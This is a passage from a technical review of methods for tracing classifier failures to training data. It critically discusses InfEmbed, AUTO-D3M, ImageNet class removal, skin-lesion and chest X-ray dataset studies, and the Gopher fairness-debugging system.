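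The wrongly labelled woman is the strongest single opponent, with a score of −8, but she may matter least, because a thousand old men have a combined score of −2,400. If the training set contains 50 such label errors, a developer who inspects the top 50 opponents will see only those, and may conclude that bad labels caused a failure that comes mainly from the imbalance. Other influence scores also favour label errors. *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging* (Myrtakis, 2025) tested several on images and tables, and found that some detect mislabelled examples well but none detects anomalous ones.

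### Benchmarks with planted faults

Wang and colleagues tested InfEmbed on the 1,235 models that Eyuboglu and colleagues had trained to evaluate Domino, each with a planted fault. The table gives InfEmbed's precision at 10, with Domino's in brackets.

| Data | Rare subgroup | Spurious correlation | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 0.65 (0.40) | 0.55 (0.45) | 0.67 (0.60) |
| Medical images | 0.57 (0.39) | 0.62 (0.60) | 0.73 (0.58) |
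| Brain recordings | 0.64 (0.60) | 0.65 (0.55) | 0.81 (0.90) |

InfEmbed leads in eight of the nine cases, and its lead is largest on rare subgroups in photographs. Unlike Domino, it needs the model's gradients and a sample of the model's training data.

They also report that InfEmbed's slices were more coherent than Domino's on the 1,219 of 1,235 models where InfEmbed won. This is weak evidence, because their measure of coherence is the quantity that k-means minimises. Precision at 10 is an independent measure, but it covers only the test slice, so a method could score perfectly on it and still identify the wrong training examples as opponents.

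On SpotCheck, Plumb and colleagues' benchmark of artificial coloured shapes, InfEmbed found 91% of the planted faults and PlaneSpot found 85%. But 15% of InfEmbed's slices matched no planted fault, against 7% of PlaneSpot's. Neither difference is reliable, because the reported error on InfEmbed's 91% is 9 points, and the error printed for its false-discovery rate, 0.62, is probably a misprint. Wang and colleagues may also have compared results from two versions of the benchmark, since they ran a reduced version but their figures for Spotlight and Domino match those from the original study.

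Replacing k-means with two other clustering algorithms gave discovery rates of 92% and 89%, so the good results seem to come from the embeddings.

### News articles that may have the wrong label

The case studies used models without planted faults. One was a language model that classified news articles from the AG News collection as world, sports, business, or science and technology. It was right on about 93% of the 7,600 test articles and made 475 errors. Nine of the 25 slices had at least ten articles and an accuracy of 10% or less. Together, these nine slices held 452 articles, of which the model classified 3% correctly, and they contained 92% of its errors.

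In one slice of 45 articles, the model classified every business story as world news. The stories nearest the slice's centre concern a British supermarket chain, a Nigerian claim against Shell and a threatened strike by cocoa farmers in Ivory Coast. Wang and colleagues suggest that the model may treat any text that names a country as world news. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would require a fresh sample of business stories that name a country, because InfEmbed, like Domino, selects examples partly for their errors.

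The largest slice they describe has 139 articles, almost all labelled science or technology and classified as business. These include a report on Intel's quarterly profits and one on Google's new search tool competing with Microsoft. Wang and colleagues think the test labels may be wrong, in which case the model was often right. The two categories also overlap, and confusion between them accounts for 55% of all errors. Opponents could have helped to show whether the training articles were labelled in the same way, but the paper lists none for AG News.

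A third slice shows that errors with similar influences may have nothing in common that a person can name. Its 20 articles include one on emergency money for a Texas welfare agency, one on a man who lies awake thinking about bank signs, and one on a casino beside a football ground. The paper gives conflicting accounts of whether the model classified them as world or sports news.

### Snakes, clocks and opponents from the wrong dataset

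Wang and colleagues analysed a ready-made ResNet-18 that was about 69% accurate on ImageNet. InfEmbed-Rule returned 25 slices, each with at least 25 images and an accuracy of 40% or less. Together the slices contained 954 images, and the network classified 34.9% of them correctly.

Most slices involve one or two pairs of similar classes. In one, the network often mistakes sidewinders for horned vipers, and the strongest opponents are pictures of horned vipers. In another, it mistakes both borzois and collies for border collies, and the opponents are pictures of border collies. Another slice exists because ImageNet has two "maillot" classes for the same object, which deleting training images wouldn't fix.

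The most surprising slice combines vine snakes with analogue clocks. All of its strongest opponents have a clock hand, which Wang and colleagues think looks to the network like a thin snake. This slice best illustrates what the method adds, because sorting failures by class would not have grouped the two together. But the explanation is based on only four pictures, and the disagreements that Johnson and colleagues found suggest that other people might explain the slice differently.

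Wang and colleagues conclude in the main text that they traced these errors to part of the training data, but they explain in the appendix that, for simplicity, they searched for the opponents among the test images. The network therefore never trained on the horned viper and clock images they found. They call this an acceptable approximation because ImageNet's training and test images come from the same distribution, and the search may well find the right kinds of image. But a network usually fits its training images better than new ones, so the training images with the largest gradients could be of different kinds. The results are best read as suggestions about where to look in the training set.

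### A planted mark in bone-age X-rays

The bone-age experiment is more informative because the researchers knew what caused the errors. The task was to assign X-rays to one of five stages of development. In the training set, they added a mark to every mid-puberty X-ray and no others, then trained a ResNet-50. The mark was a tag, a stripe or a blur, with one run for each. The test X-rays had no marks, so a model that relied on the mark would fail to recognise mid-puberty.

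In all three runs, the slice with the lowest accuracy consisted of mid-puberty X-rays. About 80% of its top 50 opponents were marked training images. Most of the strongest opponents came from the same class as the slice, which is surprising because training images usually help with test images of their own class.

Since every mid-puberty training image had a mark, "80% had the mark" means the same as "80% came from the mid-puberty class". If the five classes were equally large, about 20% of a random list of training images would come from that class, but Wang and colleagues don't give the class sizes. They also don't report the opponents of a model trained on unmarked X-rays, which would show how unusual 80% is. A developer who didn't know about the mark would have to spot it themselves, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

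### The retraining that nobody did

Wang and colleagues call the opponents the root cause of a slice's errors, but they did not test this causal claim. Neither the paper nor its appendices report retraining a model without the opponents in any case study.

Deleting images would have been a poor test for the X-rays. Removing every marked image would have removed the whole mid-puberty class, so the new model would never have predicted it. Removing only the top 50 would have left the other marked images in place, and probably the failure too. The right test would have been to replace the marked images with the unmarked originals, which the researchers had. They could then have replaced only the top 50, the top 500 and so on, and compared each result with the effect of replacing the same number of randomly chosen marked images, to see whether the ranking mattered.

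Deletion would be easy to try for the border collies. Someone could remove the strongest opponents from the training set in one run and the same number of random border collies in another, then compare the accuracy on collies and borzois. They would also need to check that the model hadn't started failing on border collies instead.

In *Groups Don't Move as One*, Choi, Heo and colleagues (2026) review earlier findings that influence estimates for neural networks differ greatly from the results of actual retraining. They report that the estimates agree better with the proximal Bregman response function, which describes what happens if someone takes the trained network and reduces the weight of certain examples, while penalising changes to its parameters and to its outputs on the training data. An opponent may therefore be an image whose removal would help this network after a small adjustment,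 rather than one whose absence from training would have prevented the failure. Choi and colleagues use the same function as the reference in their own experiments, so their results don't show what retraining would do either.

Their work also bears on the sum $v$. They show mathematically that a group's summed influence describes only the centre of its members' effects, not the spread around it. They took 100 random groups of MNIST training images, each with a tenth of the data, and split each group into two clusters. In the group they examined closely, the clusters had opposite effects on several digits. A total near zero can therefore mean that nothing in a training slice matters or that two large effects cancel. Opponents depend on a sum over test examples, where effects can cancel in the same way. InfEmbed reduces this risk because k-means chooses slices with little spread around the centre.

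Choi and colleagues also mention DeMix, a 2026 method that looks for faulty training examples directly. It represents each training example by its influence on many validation predictions, then uses a classifier to identify the faulty examples and the type of fault in each.

### AUTO-D3M: splitting a class along one direction

AUTO-D3M does include retraining. Jain and colleagues start from the datamodel vector $\tau(z)$ of each validation image, which lists the coefficients of all the training images and so plays the role of an influence explanation. For each class, the method works as follows:

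1. Stack the datamodel vectors of the class's validation images into a matrix $T$, with one row per validation image.
2. Find the top principal component of $T$, the direction in which the rows vary the most.
3. Project each row onto this direction and cut the images into two groups at a threshold $\lambda$.
4. Treat the two halves as if they were labelled groups, score the training images with D3M, delete the harmful ones and retrain.

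In the two-number example above, the validation faces labelled "old" would split by gender. Training images that improve the model's performance on old men hurt its performance on old women, so the rows for the two groups point in very different directions.

Choosing the threshold requires guessing the size of the failing group. Jain and colleagues set it so that the part with lower accuracy always holds 35% of the class's validation images. If the failing group is 5% of the class, at least six-sevenths of this part will be other images, and D3M will partly optimise for the wrong images.

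On the benchmarks, the guess worked well enough:

| Worst-group accuracy (%) | CelebA-Age | CelebA-Blond | Waterbirds | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 56.7 | 45.9 | 57.9 | 67.2 |
| AUTO-D3M | 76.0 | 83.8 | 81.0 | 75.0 |
| D3M with true validation groups | 75.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 76.0 |

AUTO-D3M matched D3M on CelebA-Age and achieved about 80% to 90% of D3M's gain on the other datasets. On all four datasets, it also beat the figures Jain and colleagues report for *Just Train Twice* (2021), which needs validation group labels. However, their Waterbirds figure for that method is suspiciously low.

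As with D3M, losses in other groups offset part of the gain on CelebA-Age. Balanced accuracy rose by only 2.1 points, so the three groups that were not originally the worst must have lost about 11 points in total, more than with D3M.

The MultiNLI result needs a larger caveat. Jain and colleagues report in a footnote that they chose the principal component "by inspection", looking for one that separated sentence pairs with negation words from those without. They could do this only because they already knew that negation was the spurious attribute. They wouldn't have needed to choose if the top component had captured negation, so the automatic procedure probably found some other difference first. The 75.0% therefore shows that the datamodel vectors contained the information, but someone who didn't know about negation might not have found it.

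### Wolves, fish and cauliflowers

Jain and colleagues then applied AUTO-D3M to ImageNet, which has no group labels. They computed datamodel vectors for a held-out tenth of the training set and looked at the images at each end of the top component in seven classes. For tench, a kind of fish, one end showed the fish with people and the other without. For cauliflower, the component separated cooked from uncooked. The other five classes were red wolf, strawberry, snorkel, howler monkey and dog sled.

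To check the repair, they sorted the 50 test images in each class by hand. They also ran D3M with hand-sorted validation images as a comparison. The results for four classes were:

| Class | What divides the groups | Ordinary training | AUTO-D3M | D3M, groups sorted by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red wolf | red coat or not | 22.6% | 39.3% | 52.4% |
| Tench | person present or not | 78.1% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
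| Cauliflower | cooked or not | 63.6% | 79.4% | 79.6% |
| Strawberry | on a plate or not | 35.6% | 50.5% | 51.9% |

The figures are worst-group accuracies. The automatic split did about as well as sorting by hand on cauliflowers and strawberries, and achieved a little over half the gain from hand sorting on red wolves. The 1.9-point improvement on tench is hardly evidence that the split helped, because it amounts to less than one image in a group of at most 50.

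The larger gains are limited evidence. Jain and colleagues don't explain how they chose the seven classes, and they note that the biases match ones known from earlier work. It is also unknown how often the top component corresponds to something recognisable in a randomly chosen class.

The accuracies also cover only images of the target class. A network can recognise more red wolves by labelling more animals as red wolves, and deleting training images of similar animals would have that effect. The scores in these experiments also ignored the effect on other classes. Overall accuracy stayed close to its original 63.97%, but with AUTO-D3M on cauliflower it fell by 0.22 points, or 110 of 50,000 test images, while at most eight more cauliflowers were classified correctly. Some of that drop may be variation between training runs. Accuracy on the classes most easily confused with each target would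 have been more informative.

The third problem is that Jain and colleagues don't compare the ImageNet deletions with random ones of the same size, as they did for CelebA-Age. Random deletion is unlikely to explain gains as large as those on red wolves, cauliflowers and strawberries, so the removed images probably did contribute to the failures. But although AUTO-D3M connects a describable test slice to training images whose removal helps, it doesn't show what those images have in common. "Uncooked" describes the cauliflowers that the network got wrong, while the deleted training images could be cooked cauliflowers, other vegetables or something else.

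### Why someone has to decide which groups count

Jain and colleagues point out that improving worst-group accuracy with no information about the groups is impossible in general. Any classifier's errors could themselves be a group, so no change to the training data can guarantee good worst-group accuracy under every possible grouping unless the resulting classifier makes no errors.

It may not be possible to say which of two classifiers is better. For example, a dataset might contain 1,000 faces, with 100 old women and 300 people in each of the other three combinations of age and gender. A hundred people wear glasses, split evenly among those other three combinations. Classifier A gets half of the old women wrong and everyone else right. Classifier B gets half of the people with glasses wrong and everyone else right. Both have an average accuracy of 95%. If age and gender define the groups,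 worst-group accuracy is 50% for A and about 94% for B. If glasses define the groups, the figures swap, and nothing in the predictions determines which grouping to use.

*ZIN* (2022) makes the related argument that input-label pairs alone can't distinguish a spurious feature from one that will keep predicting the label in new conditions. If gender and wrinkles each agreed with the age label in 80% of the training images, a purely statistical method would have no basis for choosing wrinkles over gender, whereas people would choose wrinkles because they know ageing causes them.

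A method that works without group labels must therefore assume something about the groups. InfEmbed assumes that errors worth grouping have similar influence explanations, and its user decides how large and how inaccurate a slice must be to count. AUTO-D3M assumes that the important groups are "data-isolated", meaning that the model relies on different training examples for its predictions on them than for its predictions on the rest. It also assumes that this difference is the largest source of variation within a class, and that one split is enough to separate the groups.

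These assumptions suit spurious correlations. Predictions on old women depend on the few training images of old women, while predictions on old men depend on the many images of old men. The assumptions suit other failures less well. A classifier might do badly on blurred photographs of old people because the blur hides the wrinkles, even though it relies on the same training images for blurred and sharp photographs. The blurred photographs wouldn't be data-isolated, so AUTO-D3M could easily split the class in some other way. Conversely, predictions on indoor and outdoor photographs might depend on different training images even though the classifier does equally well on both.

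*Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) observes that methods that train without group labels often still use them to choose settings, decide when to stop training and select the final model. It proposes testing methods when developers know only some of the relevant groups. Its method, MARLA, gives more weight to examples whose labels the model assigns low probability. This assumes that the model has low confidence on the neglected groups, but it also has low confidence on mislabelled examples.

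The groups a method infers don't always have to match the ones a developer cares about. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* finds that the best way to improve fairness for one set of groups is sometimes to train with a different set. This could be why AUTO-D3M, with its arbitrary 35% split, did as well on CelebA-Age as D3M did with the true groups. Measuring that result still required labels for at least some old women.

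## Removing whole ImageNet classes and skin-lesion studies

Wang and colleagues attributed particular ImageNet errors to pictures of horned vipers and border collies, but never trained a network without such pictures. Other researchers have retrained networks on a large scale after removing groups already defined in the dataset. In *A Data-Based Perspective on Transfer Learning*, Jain and colleagues removed whole classes from ImageNet and measured how this changed a network's performance on other tasks.

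Transfer learning means training a network on a large source dataset and then adapting it to a target task. In the main experiments, the researchers trained a ResNet-18 on ImageNet, froze it, and fitted only a new final layer to the target task. One target was CIFAR-10, whose ten classes include dogs, horses and frogs. The layers below the final one were trained only on ImageNet, so an ImageNet class may cause a mistake on a CIFAR-10 dog.

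### Why removing one class at a time fails

ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so a developer could retrain 1,000 times, leaving out a different class each time. But the classes include so many dog breeds that leaving out one breed would probably change very little.

Variation between training runs also makes the effect of a single class hard to measure. Over ten runs with all of ImageNet, accuracy on CIFAR-10 had a standard deviation of 0.30 percentage points. If including one class raised accuracy by 0.05 points, it would take about 290 runs with the class and 290 without it for the difference to reach two standard errors.

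The researchers instead trained 7,540 networks, each on 500 of the 1,000 classes, chosen at random. Each class was in the training data of about half the networks, so every network contributed to the estimate for every class. Training took about half an hour per network on one V100 GPU, or 157 days of GPU time in total, and the researchers used the same networks for every target task.

The influence of a source class $C$ on a target image $t$ is a difference between two averages:

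$$\mathrm{Infl}[C\to t]=\mathbb{E}_S\left[f(t;S)\mid C\subset S\right]-\mathbb{E}_S\left[f(t;S)\mid C\not\subset S\right].$$

Here $S$ is a random set of source classes, and $f(t;S)$ is the probability that a network trained on $S$ and adapted to the target task gives to the right label for image $t$. A positive value means networks trained with the class did better on the image. The calculation uses no gradients or curvature matrix.

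Suppose the source dataset has four classes (husky, beagle, minivan and bookshop), each network trains on two of them, and the target image shows a dog. A network gives "dog" a probability of 0.8 if it trained on at least one dog breed, and 0.4 otherwise.

| Source classes | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|
| husky, beagle | 0.8 |
| husky, minivan | 0.8 |
| husky, bookshop | 0.8 |
| beagle, minivan | 0.8 |
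| beagle, bookshop | 0.8 |
| minivan, bookshop | 0.4 |

The average is 0.8 with huskies and (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.67 without them, so the husky class has an influence of +0.13. Beagles have the same influence. The average is 0.67 with minivans and 0.8 without them, so their influence is −0.13, as it is for bookshops.

Minivans did no harm in this example. Their influence is negative because training on them leaves room for one fewer dog breed. When every random set has the same size, the influences of all the classes on an image must add up to zero, apart from sampling error, so a negative influence means that a class is worse than the average of the classes that could have replaced it. With 1,000 classes, this displacement effect is small for each class. A strongly negative influence is therefore still good evidence of harm, but a class with a mildly negative influence might be slightly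 useful.

On CIFAR-10 as a whole, the most helpful ImageNet classes included "tailed frog" and "sorrel horse", and the most harmful included "bookshop" and "jigsaw puzzle". The influences can also help find subgroups of test images. For example, CIFAR-10 has no ostrich label, only "bird", but the test images that benefited most from ImageNet's ostrich class looked like ostriches.

### How much the removals helped

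Jain and colleagues then removed the classes with the most negative overall influence from the full dataset and retrained. As a simpler remedy, they also tried training only on ImageNet classes that WordNet, a database of word meanings, lists as broader or narrower terms for the target classes. The table gives average accuracy over ten runs.

| Target task | Full ImageNet | Without the most harmful classes | Related classes only |
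|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 83.41% | 87.59% | 87.16% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.16% | 83.64% | 75.53% |
| CIFAR-100 | 59.37% | 61.46% | 55.21% |
| SUN397 (scenes) | 50.15% | 51.34% | – |
| Cars | 39.55% | 40.59% | 21.71% |
| Aircraft | 36.08% | 36.88% | – |
| Birdsnap | 38.42% | 39.19% | 26.74% |
| Food | 56.19% | 56.85% | 39.36% |
| Caltech-101 | 86.69% | 87.03% | 82.28% |
| Caltech-256 | 74.97% | 75.24% | 67.42% |
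| Flowers | 82.92% | 82.89% | – |

Only three tasks gained more than two points, and Flowers gained nothing.

The figures in the third column are somewhat inflated. The researchers removed different numbers of classes and reported "peak performances", so each figure is the best of several, apparently chosen by accuracy on the test images. If they tried ten different numbers of classes and all worked equally well, the highest of the ten averages would still exceed the true accuracy by about 1.5 standard errors. That excess would account for only 0.2 points of the 2.5-point gain on CIFAR-10, but nearly 0.4 points of the 0.8-point gain on Aircraft, where accuracy varied more between runs. The small improvement on Caltech-101 is also doubtful.

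Jain and colleagues also appear to have computed the influences on the same test images they used to report accuracy. This probably matters less with thousands of images per task than it would with a small test set, but a cleaner experiment would use half of the target images to choose which classes to remove and report accuracy on the other half.

The controls are better. Removing the most helpful classes reduced accuracy far more than removing random ones, so the ranking reflects the classes' effects. A ranking computed for CIFAR-10 worked better than chance on other target tasks, though not as well as rankings computed for those tasks. The rankings also worked fairly well for ResNet-50, a larger network than the ResNet-18s used to compute them.

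The gain on Pets may have come from letting the network use more of its capacity on animals. The task is to tell breeds of cats and dogs apart, and training on related classes alone, which also frees capacity for animals, did almost as well as removing the harmful classes. If this explanation is right, classes such as "jigsaw puzzle" hurt because they take up capacity that useful classes need, rather than because the network learns something false from them.

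These results are for frozen networks. Entezari et al. (2023), in *The Role of Pre-Training Data in Transfer Learning*, compared seven source datasets on nine target tasks and found that the choice of source dataset matters less as the amount of target data grows. Removing source classes will probably help less when a developer has plenty of target images and can retrain every layer.

### The dog taken for a horse

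Jain and colleagues looked at individual mistakes, because overall accuracy can't show whether removing a class fixes a particular failure. Their adapted network often classified one CIFAR-10 image of a dog as a horse. The ImageNet class "sorrel horse" (a reddish-brown horse) had a strongly negative influence on this image. When they retrained without that class, the network chose "dog" more often over 20 runs.

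To see how typical this was, they removed 14 ImageNet classes, one at a time, and trained 20 networks without each class and 20 on everything. They took the 30 pairs of class and image with the most negative influences, and in 26 of these the class was one of the 14. Removing the class made the network correct more often on 16 of the 26 images, less often on 9, and equally often on 1. A fair coin would produce a split at least as uneven as 16 to 9 about 23% of the time. They also did a larger count, using the eight images that each of the 14 classes influenced most, and the networks did better on 53% of these images and worse on 34%. This is better evidence, although the results for images affected by the same class are not independent, because they come from the same 20 networks.

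So even for the strongest influences the method found, removal made things worse about a third of the time. Part of the reason is selection, since 1,000 classes and 10,000 test images give ten million pairs, and some of the most extreme estimates will be extreme by luck.

But the sorrel-horse class is also among the most helpful for CIFAR-10 overall. Presumably, it teaches the network features that help it recognise horses, and those features also make one dog look like a horse. Deleting the class would fix the error on that dog but worsen predictions on other images. Similarly, the prolific MultiNLI crowdworker's examples helped on fiction and hurt on other genres.

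Removing a whole class can also be excessive when only some of its images are harmful. The researchers trained another 71,828 networks to estimate coefficients for individual source images, and many of the most harmful images were mislabelled or misleading. One of them, a picture of a flying lawnmower, lowered performance on a CIFAR-10 image of an aeroplane with a similar shape.

### Average effects and removal from the full set

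The influence formula compares networks trained on half of the classes. A developer with a faulty network usually wants to know something else, namely what would happen if one class disappeared and the other 999 stayed:

$$\text{effect of removal}=f(t;\text{all classes except }C)-f(t;\text{all classes}).$$

The four-class example shows that the two quantities can be far apart. The four classes include a dog breed, so a network trained on all of them gives "dog" a probability of 0.8.

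| Classes removed from the full set | Change predicted from influences | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| husky | −0.13 | 0 |
| minivan | +0.13 | 0 |
| husky and beagle | −0.27 | −0.4 |

The first row is wrong because beagles can replace huskies in the full set, and the second is wrong because removing minivans from the full set doesn't make room for anything else. The predicted loss in the third row is too small. Adding up influences has the same weakness here as it does for crowdworkers.

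Random halves don't completely solve the dog-breed problem either. If exactly 100 classes are breeds, a random set of 500 classes contains about 50 of them, with a standard deviation of about 5. Almost all of the 7,540 sets would have between 35 and 65 breeds. The data can therefore be used to estimate fairly precisely the effect of adding or removing one breed when about 50 are present, but they provide almost no information about a network trained without any dogs. Measuring that would require removing all the breeds together, or drawing random sets that include or exclude whole families of classes.

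Jain and colleagues checked their influences by estimating them from up to 6,000 of the networks and using them to predict the target accuracy of the others. The rank correlation between predicted and actual accuracy rose with the number of networks used for estimation and had not levelled off at 6,000. But the held-out networks were also trained on random halves, so this check covers the average effect, not the effect of removal from the full set. The accuracy table covers removal from the full set but doesn't include predictions of how large the gains would be.

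The difference probably also contributed to the failures in the follow-up. In one of the researchers' examples, removing the most harmful class made the prediction worse, and they suggest that the benefit of removing it didn't outweigh the loss of training images. An influence computed from training sets of equal size can't include that loss, since every network trained on 500 classes.

The right quantity depends on the purpose. Someone assembling a new dataset from many possible sources may prefer the average effect, because it doesn't depend on one particular combination. For repairing an existing model, the relevant quantity is the effect of removing a group from the full set, which a developer can measure directly when there are only a few groups.

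### Withholding one skin-lesion study at a time

The ISIC archive of skin-lesion photographs makes this practical because it combines only a few source studies. In 2021, researchers used it to study how the make-up of a training set affects different groups. They trained a network to tell malignant lesions from benign ones, then retrained it without each of five source studies in turn. They used ten random seeds for every condition and kept the number of training steps roughly equal, so that models trained on less data weren't also trained for less time.

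They measured most results by AUROC, the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen malignant lesion higher than a randomly chosen benign one. AUROC requires both kinds of lesion, so they used accuracy for two studies: SONIC, which has only benign lesions, and the 2018 JID Editorial Images, which has only malignant ones. The table gives the percentage change in performance on each study's test images, relative to a network trained on all five studies.

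| Study withheld | Images | Malignant | SONIC (accuracy) | HAM10000 (AUROC) | MSK (AUROC) | UDA (AUROC) | JID (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SONIC | 9,251 | 0% | −4.7 | +1.3 | +1.5 | +1.0 | +2.9 |
| HAM10000 | 7,775 | 14% | 0.0 | −18.0 | +0.2 | +0.2 | −1.9 |
| MSK | 3,749 | 23% | 0.0 | +1.2 | −7.8 | −3.4 | +13.5 |
| UDA | 340 | 34% | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | −2.7 | −11.5 |
| JID | 88 | 100% | 0.0 | +0.5 | −0.2 | −2.4 | −82.7 |

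(The image counts cover training and test data together; four-fifths went into training.)

Withholding a study from training always hurt performance on that study. The effects on the other four studies were mostly small, but withholding SONIC improved performance on all of them. AUROC on the non-SONIC test images rose from 0.890 to 0.905, even though withholding SONIC removed 7,401 of the 16,965 training images.

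This contradicted an assumption the researchers had made. They had modelled the loss on a group $g$ as

$$\text{loss}_g\approx\sigma_g^2\,n_g^{-p_g}+\tau_g^2\,n^{-q_g}+\delta_g,$$

where $n_g$ is the number of training examples from the group, $n$ is the number from all groups together, and the other symbols are constants fitted to data. Under this formula, extra data from any group can only help. SONIC is a counterexample.

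They also withheld the ten sub-studies that make up the five studies. Withholding MSK-2 didn't change AUROC on MSK-2 itself, although it has 1,519 images, presumably because the other sub-studies were an adequate substitute. AUROC on MSK-3 rose by 4% when the network trained without MSK-3 and fell by 23% when it trained without MSK-4, so a developer investigating failures on MSK-3 would need to look at MSK-4's training data. However, MSK-3 has only 19 malignant images in total, so about four were in the test set, far too few for a reliable AUROC.

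The results on JID are no more reliable, because its test set has about 18 images. Withholding HAM10000 lowered accuracy on JID by 1.9% in the experiment with five studies but raised it by 23% in the experiment with ten sub-studies. In principle, the researchers removed the same images from the training data in both experiments, but they had divided the archive into training and test sets differently.

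In *Representation Invariance and Allocation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) note earlier cases where a model did just as well on a subgroup when trained without any of its members, and others where an unbalanced training set improved performance on a subgroup. They varied the training mix for four vision and language models to find out when balance matters. If a model does equally well on a group without training on it, collecting more data from that group is unlikely to fix the model's failures there.

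### What differing malignancy rates do to the comparison

Withholding a study changes both the kind of photographs in the training set and the proportion of malignant lesions. Malignant lesions appear in 10.3% of the full archive's images and 18.2% of those left when SONIC is removed. A network trained without SONIC will call more lesions malignant, which automatically raises its accuracy on JID, where every lesion is malignant. The researchers noticed that gains tended to appear when they withheld a study with a low malignancy rate and tested on one with a high rate, and suggested that the difference in label distributions might be part of the reason.

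AUROC is less vulnerable to this problem because it depends only on the order of the malignancy scores, which would stay the same if a network raised them all by the same amount. The gains of 1.0% to 1.5% after withholding SONIC therefore need another explanation. One possibility is a spurious correlation. A network that recognises SONIC's photographic style can safely label everything in that style benign, and may then give low scores to malignant lesions photographed in a similar way.

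The loss of 82.7% on JID is similarly suspect. The training set included only about 70 JID images, and all showed malignant lesions. The network may have learned to associate this style of photograph with cancer. If so, withholding the study removed a shortcut rather than an ability to diagnose. Testing this would require benign lesions photographed in the same style, and JID has none.

A better control for SONIC would delete the same number of benign images at random from the whole archive. This would raise the malignancy rate just as much but leave many SONIC images in place. If AUROC improved equally, the higher malignancy rate would explain the gain; otherwise, the cause would be the SONIC images themselves.

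### Adding a hospital and creating a shortcut

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, studied the effect of adding training data instead of removing it. They trained networks to detect a disease in chest X-rays from one hospital, then added a second hospital's data and trained again. Four public datasets (MIMIC, CheXpert, NIH and PadChest) and nine labels gave 108 combinations of first hospital, second hospital and label, and they trained three seeds for each.

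They tested every network on both hospitals and measured worst-group accuracy. The four groups were X-rays with and without the disease from each hospital. This favoured the larger dataset, because the added X-rays came from the same hospital as two of the test groups. Even so, adding them lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 cases, or 43%. When the researchers shrank the combined dataset to the size of the original one, worst-group accuracy fell in 51% of cases. Removing an entire hospital from the training data would therefore often have improved worst-group accuracy across both hospitals.

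Compton and colleagues attribute this to a spurious correlation that neither dataset contains alone. Pneumonia appears in 6.82% of the 243,000 X-rays from MIMIC and in 1.31% of the 113,000 from NIH. MIMIC supplies 68% of all X-rays in the combined data but 92% of those with pneumonia. A network can therefore lower its training loss by recognising which hospital an X-ray came from.

Networks can easily recognise which hospital an X-ray came from. One trained to do this could tell MIMIC and CheXpert images from NIH and PadChest images with 99.6% accuracy, using only the central 8 by 8 pixels. The internal representations of networks trained only to detect disease also separated the hospitals almost perfectly, including hospitals they hadn't trained on.

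A network that uses this shortcut should do better on X-rays where the hospital predicts the correct label (pneumonia at MIMIC, no pneumonia at NIH) and worse on the rest, which the researchers call the leftover group. This happened in 37 of the 47 cases where worst-group accuracy fell. In 44 of the 47, the worst group was part of the leftover group, but chance alone would give about half. The worst group is probably nearly always one of the two disease groups, and one of those is in the leftover group by definition.

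Disease prevalence is a confounder here too. Adding NIH to MIMIC reduces the share of X-rays with pneumonia from 6.8% to 5.1%, so a network may diagnose pneumonia less often at both hospitals without using any shortcut. The networks were already poor at detecting it, with a median worst-group accuracy of 16%. For most diseases, the lower the added hospital's disease rate was relative to the first hospital's, the more damage adding it did. Either a shortcut or the change in prevalence could explain this pattern.

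Compton and colleagues tried to fix this by deleting disease-free X-rays from the hospital with the lower disease rate until the two rates matched. This balancing improved worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 cases where adding a hospital had hurt, but training on the balanced pair beat training on the single hospital in only 33 of those 45. In the 61 cases where adding a hospital had helped, balancing made the result worse 26 times, probably because it discards so much data. For pneumonia at MIMIC and NIH, it would delete about 91,000 of NIH's 113,000 X-rays.

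Balancing also raises the overall disease rate, from 5.1% back to 6.8% in this example, so its success doesn't prove that the shortcut caused the harm. Deleting 91,000 pneumonia-free X-rays at random from both hospitals would raise the rate by the same amount but leave the link between hospital and disease intact. If worst-group accuracy recovered just as well, the cause would be the fall in the disease rate, not the shortcut.

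## Rules that describe the census records behind a biased classifier

Hospitals and skin-lesion studies are obvious units to withhold from training, but a table of census records has no such units. A short rule based on the table's columns, such as "women aged 45 or over who are divorced or separated", can pick out a group of records instead. *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging* (Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) introduced Gopher, a system that searches for rules matching training records whose removal makes a classifier less biased.

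The failure here is a gap between two groups of people, not low accuracy. Gopher can measure the gap in three ways:

- Statistical parity compares how often each group gets the favourable prediction, such as "earns over $50,000".
- Equal opportunity makes the same comparison among people whose true label is favourable.
- Predictive parity compares how often a favourable prediction is right.

### When a slice counts as a root cause

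Let $F(\theta)$ be the gap on test data for a classifier trained on everything, and $F(\theta_{-S})$ the gap after retraining without a slice $S$. Pradhan and colleagues call $S$ a root cause of the bias if

$$0\le F(\theta_{-S})<F(\theta),$$

so removing the slice must narrow the gap without reversing it. The slice's causal responsibility is the fraction of the gap that disappears:

$$R(S)=\frac{F(\theta)-F(\theta_{-S})}{F(\theta)}.$$

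Take a classifier that predicts a high income for 30% of men and 10% of women, a gap of 20 points. Retraining without each of four slices might give these results:

| Slice removed | Share of training data | Men | Women | Gap | Responsibility | Root cause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8% | 26% | 14% | 12 | 40% | yes |
| B | 25% | 21% | 17% | 4 | 80% | yes |
| C | 20% | 18% | 23% | −5 | 125% | no, the gap reverses |
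| D | 10% | 32% | 9% | 23 | −15% | no, the gap widens |

Deleting B removes more of the gap than deleting A, but it also takes out three times as much data. Gopher therefore ranks slices by responsibility divided by share of the training data, which gives 5.0 for A and 3.2 for B. The responsibilities of A and B add up to 120%, so they aren't shares of a total.

### From broad rules to narrow ones

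The number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of columns. Gopher limits the search with a method from market-basket analysis:

1. List every rule with a single condition, such as "age 45 or over", and drop those that cover too little of the data (under 5% in most of the experiments).
2. Merge pairs of rules that differ in only one condition.
3. Keep a merged rule if it still covers enough records and has a higher estimated responsibility than both of the rules it came from.
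4. Repeat with longer rules, then rank all the survivors, skipping any that overlap too much with a higher-ranked one.

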